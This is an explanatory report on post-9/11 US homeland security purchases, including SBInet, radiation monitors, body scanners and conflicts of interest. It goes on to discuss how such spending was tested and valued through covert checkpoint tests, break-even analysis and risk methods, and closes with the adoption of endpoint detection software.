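The department bought this way because it wanted companies to be creative and because its officials had a strong sense of what the system should do, although they had not written it down. They gave the bidders a library of documents and videos, held question sessions, and asked for equipment that was already on the market. Representative Tom Davis, the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, defended the approach at a hearing published as *Management of Massive Homeland Security Contracts* (2007). He argued that an integrator can be the best choice for an agency without enough staff or technical expertise. The Coast Guard had hired one for that reason to run Deepwater, its $24 billion program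 for new ships and aircraft.

One difficulty with Davis's argument is that an agency without the expertise to design a system will also struggle to judge someone else's design. Representative Elijah Cummings, who led a subcommittee on the Coast Guard, objected that Deepwater's contractors had both identified what the program needed and supplied it.

The SBInet office was poorly equipped to oversee Boeing. In August 2006 it had filled only 69 of 252 planned jobs, and government employees held 27 of the 69. The office had four directors during the auditors' short review. To keep to its schedule, the department bypassed the two internal boards that normally examine large purchases before a contract is signed.

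Contractors also did much of the planning. *Additional Information about the SBInet Contract* (2007), a memo by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic majority staff, reported that eight of the 13 people who developed the purchasing plan worked for outside firms. Other contractors helped evaluate the bids. By December 2006, contractors made up 60 of the program office's 98 staff.

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which helped manage the contract, had advised Boeing since 1970 and worked as its subcontractor on an Air Force project. The committee's staff wrote in a memo that Booz Allen might have a conflict of interest. Gregory Giddens, who ran the program, replied that the contractors provided support and did not oversee anything, and that the department could hardly hire enough employees to meet its urgent schedule. Booz Allen denied any conflict, according to Washington Technology's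 *Waxman's accusation puts contractors on defensive* (2007). The memo showed that the firm had business ties to Boeing but gave no example of it favoring Boeing.

The department spent nearly $1 billion on a system that covered 53 miles of the Arizona border, GAO found. That is about $19 million a mile, including development costs. In 2010, GAO attributed the program's troubles to weak requirements, the limits of the equipment on the market, and a rush to meet deployment dates. Boeing received about $780 million, and some of its labor invoices gave no hours or pay rates, according to Washington Technology's *DHS paid millions in SBInet invoices without sufficient details, GAO says* (2011). Janet Napolitano, then the secretary of homeland security, cancelled further purchases in January 2011. The Migration Policy Institute's *Quiet Demise of the Virtual Fence* quotes her calling the program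 "consistently over budget, behind schedule". The department replaced it with existing equipment that it chose separately for each stretch of the Arizona border.

### Radiation monitors and puffers

American ports already had monitors that could detect radiation in a truck or shipping container, but these could not tell bomb material from harmless sources such as ceramic tiles and cat litter. The new machines, advanced spectroscopic portals, would also identify the source. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which the department set up in 2005, pushed for them. In July 2006 it awarded Raytheon, Thermo Electron and Canberra contracts worth up to about $1.2 billion.

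Congress then withheld money for full production until the secretary certified that the new monitors were significantly more effective than the old ones, a condition it had not set for SBInet. No secretary ever did. In 2011 the department gave up its plan to deploy the monitors widely, and it never spent most of the $1.2 billion.

The airport "puffer" blew bursts of air at a passenger's clothes and checked the loosened particles for explosives. After two Chechen women blew up Russian airliners in 2004, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs checkpoints at American airports, bought about 200 puffers made by General Electric and Smiths Detection for roughly $30 million. TSA found that the machines worked poorly in airports and were hard to maintain, and it cancelled the program in 2006, according to the investigative news organization ProPublica. TSA had tested earlier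 models but had not tested the ones it bought in a working airport, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009).

The government made both purchases too quickly, but the public record does not show that sellers caused the haste. A federal office pushed for the radiation monitors, and TSA was under pressure to respond to a recent attack. The companies profited from orders that officials already wanted to place.

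### Body scanners

Body scanners show what a person is carrying under their clothes, including plastics and powders that a metal detector misses. Two companies sold them to TSA. Rapiscan's machine used a very low dose of X-rays, and L-3 Communications' machine used millimeter waves, a form of low-energy radio wave.

After a man attempted to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in December 2001, TSA tried Rapiscan's scanner in Orlando, but travelers objected that its images amounted to a strip search. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security, then under Secretary Michael Chertoff, ordered five of the machines. TSA began testing both Rapiscan's and L-3's scanners in 2007 and at first chose L-3's.

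In 2009 Congress included $300 million for checkpoint equipment in its economic stimulus law and required agencies to commit the money by the end of September 2010. In the summer of 2009 TSA ordered 150 scanners from Rapiscan for $25 million, the start of a contract worth $173 million. TSA said that companies had competed for the contract. That may be true, but according to a Washington Post report that Deseret News reprinted, only Rapiscan had a qualifying machine when the money became available, because its software made the images less graphic. L-3 qualified within months.

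Rapiscan also more than tripled its annual lobbying budget between 2006 and 2008, to nearly $420,000. It hired a former aide to the chairman of the House subcommittee that funds the Department of Homeland Security, and built a factory in the chairman's district. Peter Kant, a Rapiscan executive, said the company needed to explain its technology to the government, "and that's what lobbying is". The lawmakers who had received its campaign contributions either declined to comment or denied any effect on TSA's choice.

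On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight to Detroit. At the time TSA had 40 scanners at 19 airports and planned to buy 878. It raised the planned number to 1,800, according to GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014).

Sellers had more influence over the evidence that the X-ray machines were safe. In 1998 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended federal safety rules for scanners that X-ray people. The FDA relied instead on a voluntary standard written by a 15-member committee. Six members represented scanner manufacturers, and five came from the customs service and California's prisons, which used the machines. ProPublica found no independent scientists among the 15. An FDA engineer said that writing a mandatory standard could take a decade. Once the scanners were in airports, Rapiscan did the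 annual inspections itself. Each scan gave about a thousandth of the dose of a chest X-ray, so the committee may well have been right about safety, but the government had little evidence of its own.

When TSA planned upgrades, it again relied on vendors' estimates, this time for the schedule. It did not use advice available from the national laboratories, and it began testing one set of upgrades 17 months late.

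In 2012 Congress required every scanner to show a generic outline instead of an image of the passenger's body. L-3 produced software to do this, but Rapiscan could not. ProPublica reported an allegation that Rapiscan had falsified a software test, which the company denied. In January 2013 TSA cancelled Rapiscan's contract, and the company had to remove its machines at its own expense (TSA, *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated*, 2013). At that point 174 of them were in 30 airports and another 76 were in storage, according to Gulf News. That year TSA also cut its planned total of scanners back to 878, the number it had intended to buy before the bombing attempt. GAO still expected the scanners to cost more than $3.5 billion over their lifetimes.

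### Chertoff and the revolving door

Chertoff left office in January 2009 and within days started a consulting firm, the Chertoff Group. After the Detroit attempt, he gave dozens of interviews urging the government to buy more scanners. His firm's clients included Rapiscan, which made scanners. Deseret News reported that he said little about this connection and disclosed it on CNN only when asked. He also did not mention it in an article for the Washington Post, according to HuffPost's *Fear Pays*.

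The Chertoff Group replied that it had worked for Rapiscan for only four months in 2009, had played no part in selling scanners to TSA, and did not lobby. It added that nobody had paid Chertoff for his public statements and that they reflected views he had long held. Rapiscan said the work had nothing to do with aviation security. When ProPublica asked the department for any correspondence with Chertoff about scanners, the department said it could find none.

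Chertoff's order for five scanners in 2005 supports part of this reply. He favored the machines four years before Rapiscan became a client, so the fee cannot explain his original opinion. But viewers who heard a former secretary recommend a product needed to know about the fee to judge his advice. His opinion carried weight in Congress. Representative Jason Chaffetz, who had sponsored a bill to limit the scanners, recalled colleagues asking who he was to challenge Secretary Chertoff. The bill passed the House but died in the Senate. Chaffetz, having lost, may have overstated Chertoff's influence on the outcome.

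People often move between government and the companies it buys from, a pattern called the revolving door. Chertoff's firm eventually recruited at least 11 senior officials from his old department. His predecessor, Tom Ridge, joined the board of a company that tracked cargo for the Pentagon. People also moved the other way. The Intercept (2015) reported that a Rapiscan lobbyist, Christopher Romig, took a job that year with the House subcommittee that oversees TSA's budget.

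A company can have honest reasons to hire a former official, who knows how the department works and which threats it takes seriously. But officials who hope for such a job may go easy on a future employer, and former colleagues may trust an ex-official's advice without asking who pays for it. Federal law bars a former cabinet secretary from lobbying his old department for two years. It does not stop him from praising a type of product on television, or from advising a company on how to approach the department, as long as he does not contact the department himself.

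### Capture, haste and poor management

The four purchases went wrong in different ways:

| Purchase | Who shaped the choice | Sellers | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBInet | Bidders, then Boeing, with contractors on the planning staff | Boeing | Nearly $1 billion | 53 miles covered, cancelled in 2011 |
| Advanced radiation monitors | A government office | Raytheon, Thermo Electron, Canberra | Up to $1.2 billion, mostly unspent | Wide deployment dropped in 2011 |
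| Puffers | TSA | General Electric, Smiths Detection | About $30 million | Cancelled in 2006 |
| Body scanners | TSA and Congress, with manufacturers helping to set the safety standard | Rapiscan, L-3 | Over $3.5 billion expected | Rapiscan's removed in 2013, L-3's kept |

SBInet is the clearest case of vendor capture. The department asked companies to propose a strategy, then had the winner build the system. Bidders competed, but none of them gained by suggesting a smaller system, and the department bypassed the internal boards that might have done so. The department's choices after 2011 are some evidence of what it would have bought without Boeing's design, though by then it could also learn from five years of mistakes. Poor management also accounts for a good part of the loss, since the office went through four directors in a few months and would have had trouble even with an honest and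 excellent design.

The body scanner program partly fits the definition of vendor capture, since manufacturers helped write the safety standard, inspected their own machines and set the timetable for upgrades. The decision to buy hundreds of scanners probably does not fit, because a man had just carried a bomb past a metal detector and members of Congress were demanding machines that could find explosives. TSA would almost certainly have bought some type of scanner regardless of who promoted them on television. Rapiscan's lobbying was ordinary, and officials recognized it as lobbying. The company also lost its contract after it failed to meet a clear requirement.

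The purchases of puffers and radiation monitors show haste but not vendor influence. Deploying a machine before testing it helps the seller, who gets paid sooner and avoids a possible bad test result, but officials in a hurry can make that mistake on their own. Spending deadlines also encourage hasty purchases. The stimulus money did not require TSA to choose Rapiscan, but it made waiting for L-3 look risky.

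These problems have different remedies. A rule requiring testing before deployment might have prevented purchases that went wrong through haste, as Congress's condition on the radiation monitors did. Such a rule would have helped less with SBInet, because nobody had written down what the system had to achieve, so testers would have had no standard to apply. The department needed someone with nothing to sell to write that requirement.

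### Conflict-of-interest rules

The US procurement rules on organizational conflicts of interest have tried since the 1960s to keep advice and sales apart. The contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, has to look for such conflicts early and to avoid, neutralize or mitigate any serious ones before awarding a contract. Tillipman describes three kinds:

- Impaired objectivity arises when a contractor's other business gives it a financial reason to offer biased advice. The House committee's staff suspected Booz Allen of this, because it helped to manage Boeing's contract while having business with Boeing elsewhere.
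- Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps to set the terms of a purchase in which it could later compete. A sensor maker that drafts the specification for a border system might set the required range at a figure that only its own sensor reaches.
- Unequal access to information arises when a contractor learns something confidential on one government job, such as a rival's prices, that helps it to win another.

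In 2006 these rules did not stop Boeing from designing a system that it would also build. They barred a firm that gave technical direction on a system from supplying it, but only if the firm did not have overall responsibility for the system, and Boeing did. Under the same rules, an outside engineer who had advised only on the radar could not have sold the department one.

Congress closed part of this gap in 2007. For homeland security contracts signed after July 1 of that year, a lead systems integrator on a major system may have no direct financial interest in developing or building any part of it. The integrator may still build a part if the secretary certifies that it won the work in a competition and that the department guarded against conflicts of interest in the selection, or if another contractor chose it through a process it did not control. The law did not cover Boeing's contract,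 which the company had signed nine months before the cutoff. Congress put similar limits on the Defense Department, and in 2010 it told the Coast Guard to stop using private integrators. GAO found that the Coast Guard had by then taken back many of the integrator's functions.

The general rules on conflicts changed much less. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, told the Senate in 2024 that they were outdated. She thought they belonged with the rules on improper business practices, and that placing them with the rules on contractors' qualifications encouraged some officials to treat the check as a formality. The regulation had no standard contract clause on conflicts, so each agency wrote its own. Contracting officers had to rely heavily on what companies disclosed about themselves, and the regulation gave them little guidance on how to handle the conflicts they found. Some never looked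 for conflicts, and others excluded companies without good reason because they feared a legal challenge from a losing bidder.

Regulators proposed a rewrite of the conflict-of-interest rules in 2011 but withdrew it ten years later. In 2022 a House committee investigated the consultancy McKinsey, which had allegedly advised the FDA while working for opioid manufacturers. That December Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. The act gave regulators 18 months to write better definitions, up-to-date examples and standard clauses that agencies could use.

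They missed the deadline. The proposed rule came out in January 2025, and three months later President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire procurement regulation. In March 2026 Hedtler-Gaudette, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, was still asking a House committee to press, and if necessary coerce, the executive branch to update the rules on conflicts of interest.

Reformers also disagree about how strict a new rule should be. At present a company can often both advise and sell if it follows a mitigation plan, such as keeping its advisers apart from its sales staff. In *Fear and loathing in Defense IT*, Weiler, who heads a council that promotes commercial technology in government, calls for Congress to ban such plans. He argues that they are unenforceable and that large contractors use them to take both roles. Tillipman warns that rigid rules drive small and new companies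 out of government work, and argues that some conflicts are minor enough to accept. Weiler's ban would cause few problems where many firms understand a technology, because an agency could hire one to advise and another to sell, but where only two or three do, it could leave the agency with no adviser.

Even a strict conflict-of-interest rule would cover only companies that hold or seek a government contract. The executives in Jackson's auditorium could tell the department how to do its business with no conflict to declare, because none of them yet had a contract to advise on SBInet. Nor would the rule have restricted what Chertoff, a private citizen, said about scanners.

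By 2026 the department was again spending heavily and in a hurry, this time on immigration enforcement. Hedtler-Gaudette told the committee that the department had awarded $3.6 billion without competition in the first six months of the fiscal year, compared with $2.5 billion in all of the previous year. The department awarded one contract for deportation flights, worth up to $915 million, with only limited competition, and one of its officials acknowledged in court documents that the award had an "appearance of favoritism".

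## Testing and valuing the post-9/11 spending

Boeing's border system failed publicly, but much of what the United States bought after September 11, 2001 went into service. Officials then had to find out whether it made anyone safer. Attacks on that scale are too rare to provide a test, so evaluators staged mock attacks to see whether the defenses would detect them, and calculated how many real attacks a defense would have to stop to be worth its price.

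### Rehearsed tests of the radiation monitors

In February and March 2007, the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office tested the new radiation monitors for ports, seeking the certification that Congress required before full production. At the Nevada Test Site, it ran containers of radioactive material past both the new and old monitors.

Before the formal tests, the office held dry runs and dress rehearsals. The three vendors recorded the radiation from the samples and adjusted their software to recognize it. The formal tests then used almost all the same materials, mostly in the same combinations. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2007) objected that the vendors were very unlikely to meet such favorable conditions at a real port.

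Two other choices in the tests also favored the new monitors. A smuggler can hide bomb material among harmless radioactive goods, whose radiation masks it. Scientists from the national laboratories warned the office in November 2006 that its masking materials were too weak. The office replied that it could not get stronger ones before the certification date of June 26, 2007. It also said that its materials matched the average cargo at a New York terminal, but a smuggler could choose cargo well above the average in radioactivity. The testers also put the existing system at a disadvantage by leaving out a required step. When a handheld detector gives an unclear result, customs officers must send the data to a customs laboratory for advice.

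The office had run extra tests that it described as blind, meaning that neither its testers nor the vendors knew what each container held. GAO found that some of the nuclear materials in those tests were the same ones technicians used every day to calibrate the monitors. The office had also not asked the government's measurement institute how many runs it needed for a statistically meaningful result.

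The vendors helped shape the evidence for this purchase, though they had not pushed for it. They tuned their machines on the test samples and kept staff on site to make repairs and check the data. GAO concluded that the results could not support a decision to start full production.

### Undercover tests at airport checkpoints

In June 2015 ABC News reported that a red team, undercover testers who play the attacker to see whether a defense holds, had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure came from officials who knew the results of a classified report (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

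Seventy attempts is a small sample, but bad luck cannot explain such a low detection rate. If the attempts were typical, the true rate was probably below about 12 percent.

John Roth, the department's inspector general, whose auditors had carried out the tests, could not discuss the figures in public. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015) told senators that the auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes, not the dozens ABC had reported, and had found similar results at each. He blamed the technology, the procedures and human error, and said the auditors had found "layers of security simply missing".

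In 2013 TSA's administrator, John Pistole, explained similar bad results by calling the agency's own red team "super terrorists" who knew the screening rules and could hide things that the best real terrorists could not. This is a fair objection to tests that depend on inside knowledge, but not to the 2015 tests, because Roth's testers were ordinary auditors with no special training.

Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* explains why TSA's own tests had produced better results. Local airport staff ran many of them, and some airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognize. Testers who sympathized with the screeners may also have given themselves away unintentionally. When TSA hired an outside contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports, the screeners did worse, and TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

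Screeners also passed their annual proficiency reviews on the first try nearly 95 percent of the time in 2015, according to GAO. An examiner watches the screener during these reviews, so they measure whether he can do a proper pat-down. What matters to passengers is whether he does one during ordinary work, which covert tests measure.

Better tests do not help if nobody acts on the results. In 2016, GAO found that TSA headquarters sent airports recommendations based on its covert tests but neither required airports to follow them nor tracked which ones did. Roth's office tested checked-baggage screening in 2009 and 2014 and found no improvement after more than $550 million of further spending. When it repeated the checkpoint tests two years after the ABC story, it again found weaknesses in both the screeners' work and the equipment, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert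 Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017).

### The ADE 651

A simple test would have shown that the ADE 651, a handheld "bomb detector," did not work. The British businessman James McCormick sold it to the Iraqi government after the 2003 invasion. It was a plastic grip with a hinged antenna, and it had no power source or working electronics. Iraq spent tens of millions of dollars on the devices, and its police relied on them at checkpoints in Baghdad while bombers continued to kill people there. In 2013 a London court convicted McCormick of fraud and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

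This was deception, so it falls outside vendor capture, but it shows how long a buyer can fail to notice that a security product does nothing. The antenna swings when the operator tilts his wrist slightly, which he may do without noticing. If he already suspects a car, the antenna is likely to point at it. The device also seems to be right most of the time because most cars carry no bomb. If one car in 10,000 carries explosives, a guard who waves every car through is right 99.99 percent of the time.

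A blind trial removes both illusions. An assistant rolls a die to choose one of four identical boxes, puts explosives in it and leaves before the operator comes in, so nobody in the room knows which box is the right one. They do this 20 times, and agree beforehand that the device must find the right box at least 12 times to pass. Somebody guessing would be right about five times and would reach 12 in about one trial in a thousand. A detector that finds the right box 80 percent of the time would pass in 99 trials out of 100. The trial takes about a day and costs less than one of the devices.

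### What makes a test fair

In a fair test, nobody who could influence the result knows which samples are which. The seller hands over the product in the form it will sell and then stays away, so that it can't tune the machine to the samples. The buyer writes down the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise an official who has already promised to buy can decide afterward that 60 percent is good enough.

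The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office did much better on its second attempt. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) describes a round of tests, begun in 2008, in which vendors did not help run the performance tests. The test plan set conditions that the monitors had to meet before each phase could begin or end, and the office followed them even when this caused delays. Customs officers, who would use the equipment, took part and demanded that it run for 40 hours without new problems before it went to a real port. A separate branch of the department was to lead the last phase.

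The new monitors did much less well in the fairer tests. They were better than the old ones at finding certain nuclear materials behind light shielding about as thick as the government's guidance assumed. With slightly less shielding, both kinds of monitor often found the material, and with slightly more, both had difficulty. One vendor ran into severe problems and fell behind. Customs suspended the other's field trial after two weeks because its monitors were sending more trucks for a second inspection than the old ones did, although a main reason for buying them was to reduce those inspections.

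Even these tests had a low pass mark. To count as a significant improvement, the new monitors had to be only marginally better than the old ones at detecting certain bomb materials during the first inspection. GAO also noted that the office had not finished tuning the old monitors' software, so the tests did not compare the new monitors with the old ones at their best. A new monitor cost about $822,000 over its lifetime and an old one about $308,000. A buyer who sets the pass mark in advance can still set it too low, so it matters who chooses it and whether they want the purchase to go ahead.

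### Break-even analysis

A test can show that a monitor catches a smuggler's container but not how often smugglers will send one. Grigg's formula for the value of a security product needs that probability, which nobody knows. Break-even analysis gets around the problem by working backward from the cost:

attacks needed per year = annual cost ÷ (risk reduction × loss per attack)

The risk reduction is the share of the expected damage that the measure prevents. The calculation gives the number of attacks that would have to occur each year, if there were no defenses, for the measure to justify its cost. The official then only has to judge whether that number is believable.

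The best-known use of the method is Mueller and Stewart's *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014). Mueller is a political scientist with a post at the libertarian Cato Institute, and Stewart is an engineer who studies risk. They estimated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before September 11. That figure covers $50 billion of federal homeland security spending, $15 billion of intelligence work and $10 billion from states and cities. It leaves out private spending and the time passengers lose in airport lines.

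They put the loss from the September 11 attacks at $200 billion, including the lost business that followed, and assumed that the extra spending halved the risk. The calculation is then

$75 billion ÷ (0.5 × $200 billion) = 0.75 attacks a year,

or three attacks the size of September 11 every four years. The extra spending would stop half of them and so prevent $75 billion of damage a year, which is exactly what it costs. For smaller attacks the required number rises quickly:

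| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed a year if spending halves the risk | If it removes the risk entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 | 750 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 | 150 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 | 15 |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 | 0.08 |
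| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Mueller and Stewart find these numbers implausibly high and conclude that the increase was too large. For Boston-size attacks, the record clearly supports them. They assume that older measures and an alert public already removed 45 percent of the risk and that the new spending removed another 50 percent, leaving 5 percent. If there had been 300 such attacks a year to stop, about 15 a year would still have succeeded, but the country had one in the twelve years they studied.

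The record alone is much weaker evidence about attacks the size of September 11. On the same assumptions, 0.75 attempts a year would lead to one success about every 27 years, so twelve years without one proves very little. The plots that came to light are better evidence. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases since 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence inside the United States. The plotters killed 19 people, 16 with guns and three with homemade bombs. Some hoped to topple large buildings, but none seems to have come close to being able to.

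Some security spending looks justified under this method. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that work cut the risk by 90 percent, it would pay for itself provided that one attack like September 11 would otherwise occur every 60 years, a rate some readers will find believable. Mueller and Stewart also think that hardened cockpit doors look cost-effective. Even if such an attack would otherwise occur only once every 500 years, a hypothetical measure that cost $40 million a year and cut the risk by a tenth would pay for itself.

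### Four weak points

The first weak point is the assumption that the spending removed 50 percent of the risk, which nobody measured. Mueller and Stewart thought this figure generous, and it matters surprisingly little to the result for the total of $75 billion. Assuming that the spending removed all the risk only halves the number of attacks needed to justify it, and any figure below 50 percent makes the spending look worse.

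The assumed risk reduction can also decide whether a single measure is worth its cost. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights, cost about $800 million in 2015. If the marshals cut the risk of another September 11 by 10 percent, they would need to face one such attempt every 25 years to be worth the money. If they cut it by 0.1 percent, because locked cockpit doors and passengers who fight back already provide most of the protection, they would need to face four a year. GAO reported that TSA had no data on how effective the marshals were. Covert tests can help estimate how much a checkpoint reduces risk, which is one reason to run them honestly.

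Rare catastrophes are a more serious difficulty, because a few very large events make up most of the expected damage. *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, an earlier study by Stewart and Mueller, compares the cost of the spending with the lives it might save. It cites a database with 3,338 deaths from terrorism in the United States between 1970 and 2001, or about 104 a year. September 11 and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 account for all but 144 of them, and without those two attacks the average is between four and five deaths a year. Whether to expect five deaths a year or a hundred depends on how often one believes such attacks will happen, and 32 years of data are too few to determine that. The study's estimate of $64 million to $600 million for each life saved was far above the $1 million to $10 million that regulators usually accept, but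 the range is wide because of this kind of uncertainty.

Including a nuclear attack changes the estimate most. Suppose that without any defenses terrorists would destroy part of New York with a nuclear weapon once a century, at a cost of $5 trillion, and repeat September 11 every 20 years. The expected damage would be $50 billion a year from nuclear attacks and $10 billion a year from the others. Spending that halved both risks would be worth $30 billion a year, less than half of the $75 billion spent. For the spending to break even, the chance of a nuclear attack without defenses would have to be about one in 36 each year. Mueller thinks the true chance is very small. It is also doubtful that the spending halved the nuclear risk, since both the old and new port monitors could detect certain bomb materials only when they had little or no shielding.

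Critics of break-even analysis can also say that it undercounts fear. Mueller and Stewart include indirect losses, so they put the loss from the Boston bombing, which killed three people, at five times the loss from the Fort Hood shooting, which killed thirteen. The four-day search for the Boston bombers closed businesses and kept visitors away from a city that produces nearly $1 billion a day. Mueller and Stewart do not give extra weight to deaths caused by terrorists, although a study for the department had proposed counting them double. Counting them double would add about $20 billion to the loss from September 11 but lower the number of attacks needed to break even only from 0.75 to 0.68 a year.

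Counting the wars that followed September 11 changes the calculation far more than changing the value placed on each death. Mueller and Stewart leave the wars out of their main calculation. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes put the cost of the Iraq war at $3 trillion, and if another attack would bring another war as costly, the extra security spending would break even at roughly one attack every 21 years. Mueller and Stewart answer that after 2001 the country paid for both the security and the wars, so one did not replace the other. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the wars followed an attack that had already happened and the spending was meant to prevent the next one. The stronger reply is that a government chooses whether to go to war, so it could avoid that loss at no cost by not doing so.

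The last difficulty is that some plots may never become public, either because officials keep them secret or because security deterred the plotters. Mueller and Stewart doubt that there were many secret ones. Officials repeatedly told the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest that they had stopped attacks they could not discuss, but gave her nothing when she asked for even general descriptions to print. Police usually announce successes quickly. It would also be odd if most of the public plots were feeble and only the hidden ones were dangerous.

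Their argument about deterrence is weaker. They point out that there were few plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new measures were in place. They add that a determined terrorist could always pick an easier target, since those who wanted to attack the military usually chose recruiting offices in cities over guarded bases. But that example shows that guards did change what attackers did. If an attacker turns to a target where he does less harm, the guards have prevented some damage, though less than the full loss at the base.

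TSA could not say how much its measures deterred attackers. Air marshal officials cited the absence of hijackings on American airlines since 2002. Like the uneventful Year 2000 rollover, that record is consistent with either an effective defense or a small threat. Other officials had slightly better evidence, a 2014 article in an al-Qaeda magazine that advised attackers to avoid airports with a certain kind of security. GAO did not accept that deterrence is impossible to measure. Researchers told it that TSA could let covert testers choose their own method of attack and see which defenses they tried to avoid. That would give TSA some evidence about deterrence, though testers may choose differently from terrorists who are willing to die.

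### Air marshals in two studies

One later study seems to contradict the skeptics about air marshals. In *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis, 2020), Farrow and von Winterfeldt looked at two research projects that the department could put to use, one on airport patrols and the other on assigning air marshals to international flights. They estimated large net benefits for both and tested the result against a wide range of assumptions.

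Mueller and Stewart, by contrast, judged that the marshals and the body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's whole counterterrorism effort and reduced risk negligibly. The two findings are compatible because Farrow and von Winterfeldt valued an improvement in how the marshals are assigned, while Mueller and Stewart assessed the service as a whole.

Suppose that better scheduling lets the same marshals cover 5 percent more of the risky flights. Hiring enough marshals to get that extra coverage would cost about 5 percent of $800 million, or $40 million a year. If the scheduling system costs $2 million a year, it appears to be worth $38 million a year more than it costs. This reasoning works only if the marshals are worth the $800 million, because 5 percent more coverage adds almost nothing to safety if the existing coverage adds almost nothing.

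Farrow and von Winterfeldt acknowledge that their method relies on what they call the rationality assumption, which in effect treats the agency as already spending its money sensibly. The assumption lets them value an increase in security without knowing the level of security, but Mueller and Stewart dispute it. The study is good evidence that the department should use its marshals well, but weak evidence about how many it should employ.

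The department funds von Winterfeldt's research center at the University of Southern California, which has done many such studies. *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022), which the department also funded, draws lessons from 25 of them. A customer's money is a less obvious source of bias than a seller's, since the department gains from learning that a project failed. But its research managers would rather hear that their projects were worth the money, so an evaluator with no ties to those managers would be worth having for at least some of the studies.

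### The department's own methods

The arithmetic above is simple, and an agency with $50 billion a year to spend could have done it before buying. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine how the department analyzed risk. After nearly two years of work, the council reported in 2010 that it thought the department's methods for natural disasters were close to the state of the art. For terrorism it found no method yet adequate to support decisions, and it advised readers to place "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, add that the council sometimes could not tell what problem an analysis was meant to solve.

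The department often made a basic error when it decided which sites to protect. It gave each site up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. Risk is a probability multiplied by a loss, so a site with no chance of being attacked should score zero. Under the department's method, a dam that scored 70 for vulnerability and consequences and zero for likelihood would rank above a station that scored 40 and 20, with 70 points to the station's 60.

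A scale like this also ranks sites only against one another. It can show which site most needs protection but not whether protecting any of them is worth the cost, and a department with a fixed sum to distribute may never have to consider that question. GAO asked for a full comparison of costs and benefits before the department scanned every container bound for the United States. The department agreed that the study would be useful but said it would heavily burden its resources. Mueller and Stewart thought a few skilled analysts could have done it in a year or less.

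Outside researchers had produced few studies that could show whether counterterrorism programs worked. In 2006, Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley published the first systematic review of these programs. *The Billion Dollar Question* (Chicago Policy Review, 2014) reports that they started with more than 20,000 documents and found only seven that met their minimum standard for judging a program's effects. The researchers cited figures showing that annual federal spending on counterterrorism rose from $7.2 billion in 1998 to $88.1 billion in 2005.

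The seven studies were not encouraging. Fortifying embassies had no statistically clear effect on attacks against them, and military retaliation was associated with more terrorism in the short run. Airport metal detectors were associated with fewer hijackings but more attacks of other kinds, which suggests that some terrorists changed their methods. Counting only hijackings would therefore overstate the benefit of metal detectors, which would be smaller, and perhaps zero, if all attacks were counted.

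## How endpoint security software became a federal requirement, 2021 to 2024

In December 2020, American officials learned that Russian intelligence had broken into several federal agencies through a software update. Within ten months, the White House ordered civilian agencies to deploy endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on computers and servers, flags suspected intrusions and helps stop them. Meanwhile Microsoft, which sells EDR and whose login software the Russians had exploited, began giving agencies its own security tools free for up to a year. The threat was real and the government's own experts favored EDR, but people dispute how agencies came to choose the product.

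### How EDR differs from antivirus software

Older antivirus software computes a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes from known malicious programs. *SafeGuard* (2026) describes a small security system that works this way. Its designers chose the method because it needs little computing power and its decisions are easy to explain, but they acknowledge that it cannot detect threats not yet on the list.

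EDR looks at behavior as well as files, and it keeps a record:

1. A small program on each endpoint, meaning a laptop, phone or server, records events such as which programs start and what they connect to.
2. The software compares those events with rules that describe how attackers usually behave, and raises an alert when they match.
3. An analyst asks the device for more detail and looks back through the record to see how the intruder got in.
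4. The analyst, or the software itself, responds, for example by cutting the device off from the network.

Suppose an employee opens an emailed invoice. The document starts a hidden command program, which downloads a file from an unfamiliar address and reads the passwords stored on the computer. If the file is new, software that relies on fingerprints lets it through. EDR can raise an alert because documents don't normally start command programs, and it can later show the agency which passwords the intruder took.

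*After the Breach* (2024) explains that attackers can often evade the detection rules in endpoint detection and response (EDR) software by changing an attack slightly, and cites a finding that nearly 70 percent of organizations struggle to keep up with the alerts. An agency that buys EDR therefore also has to pay people to read the alerts.

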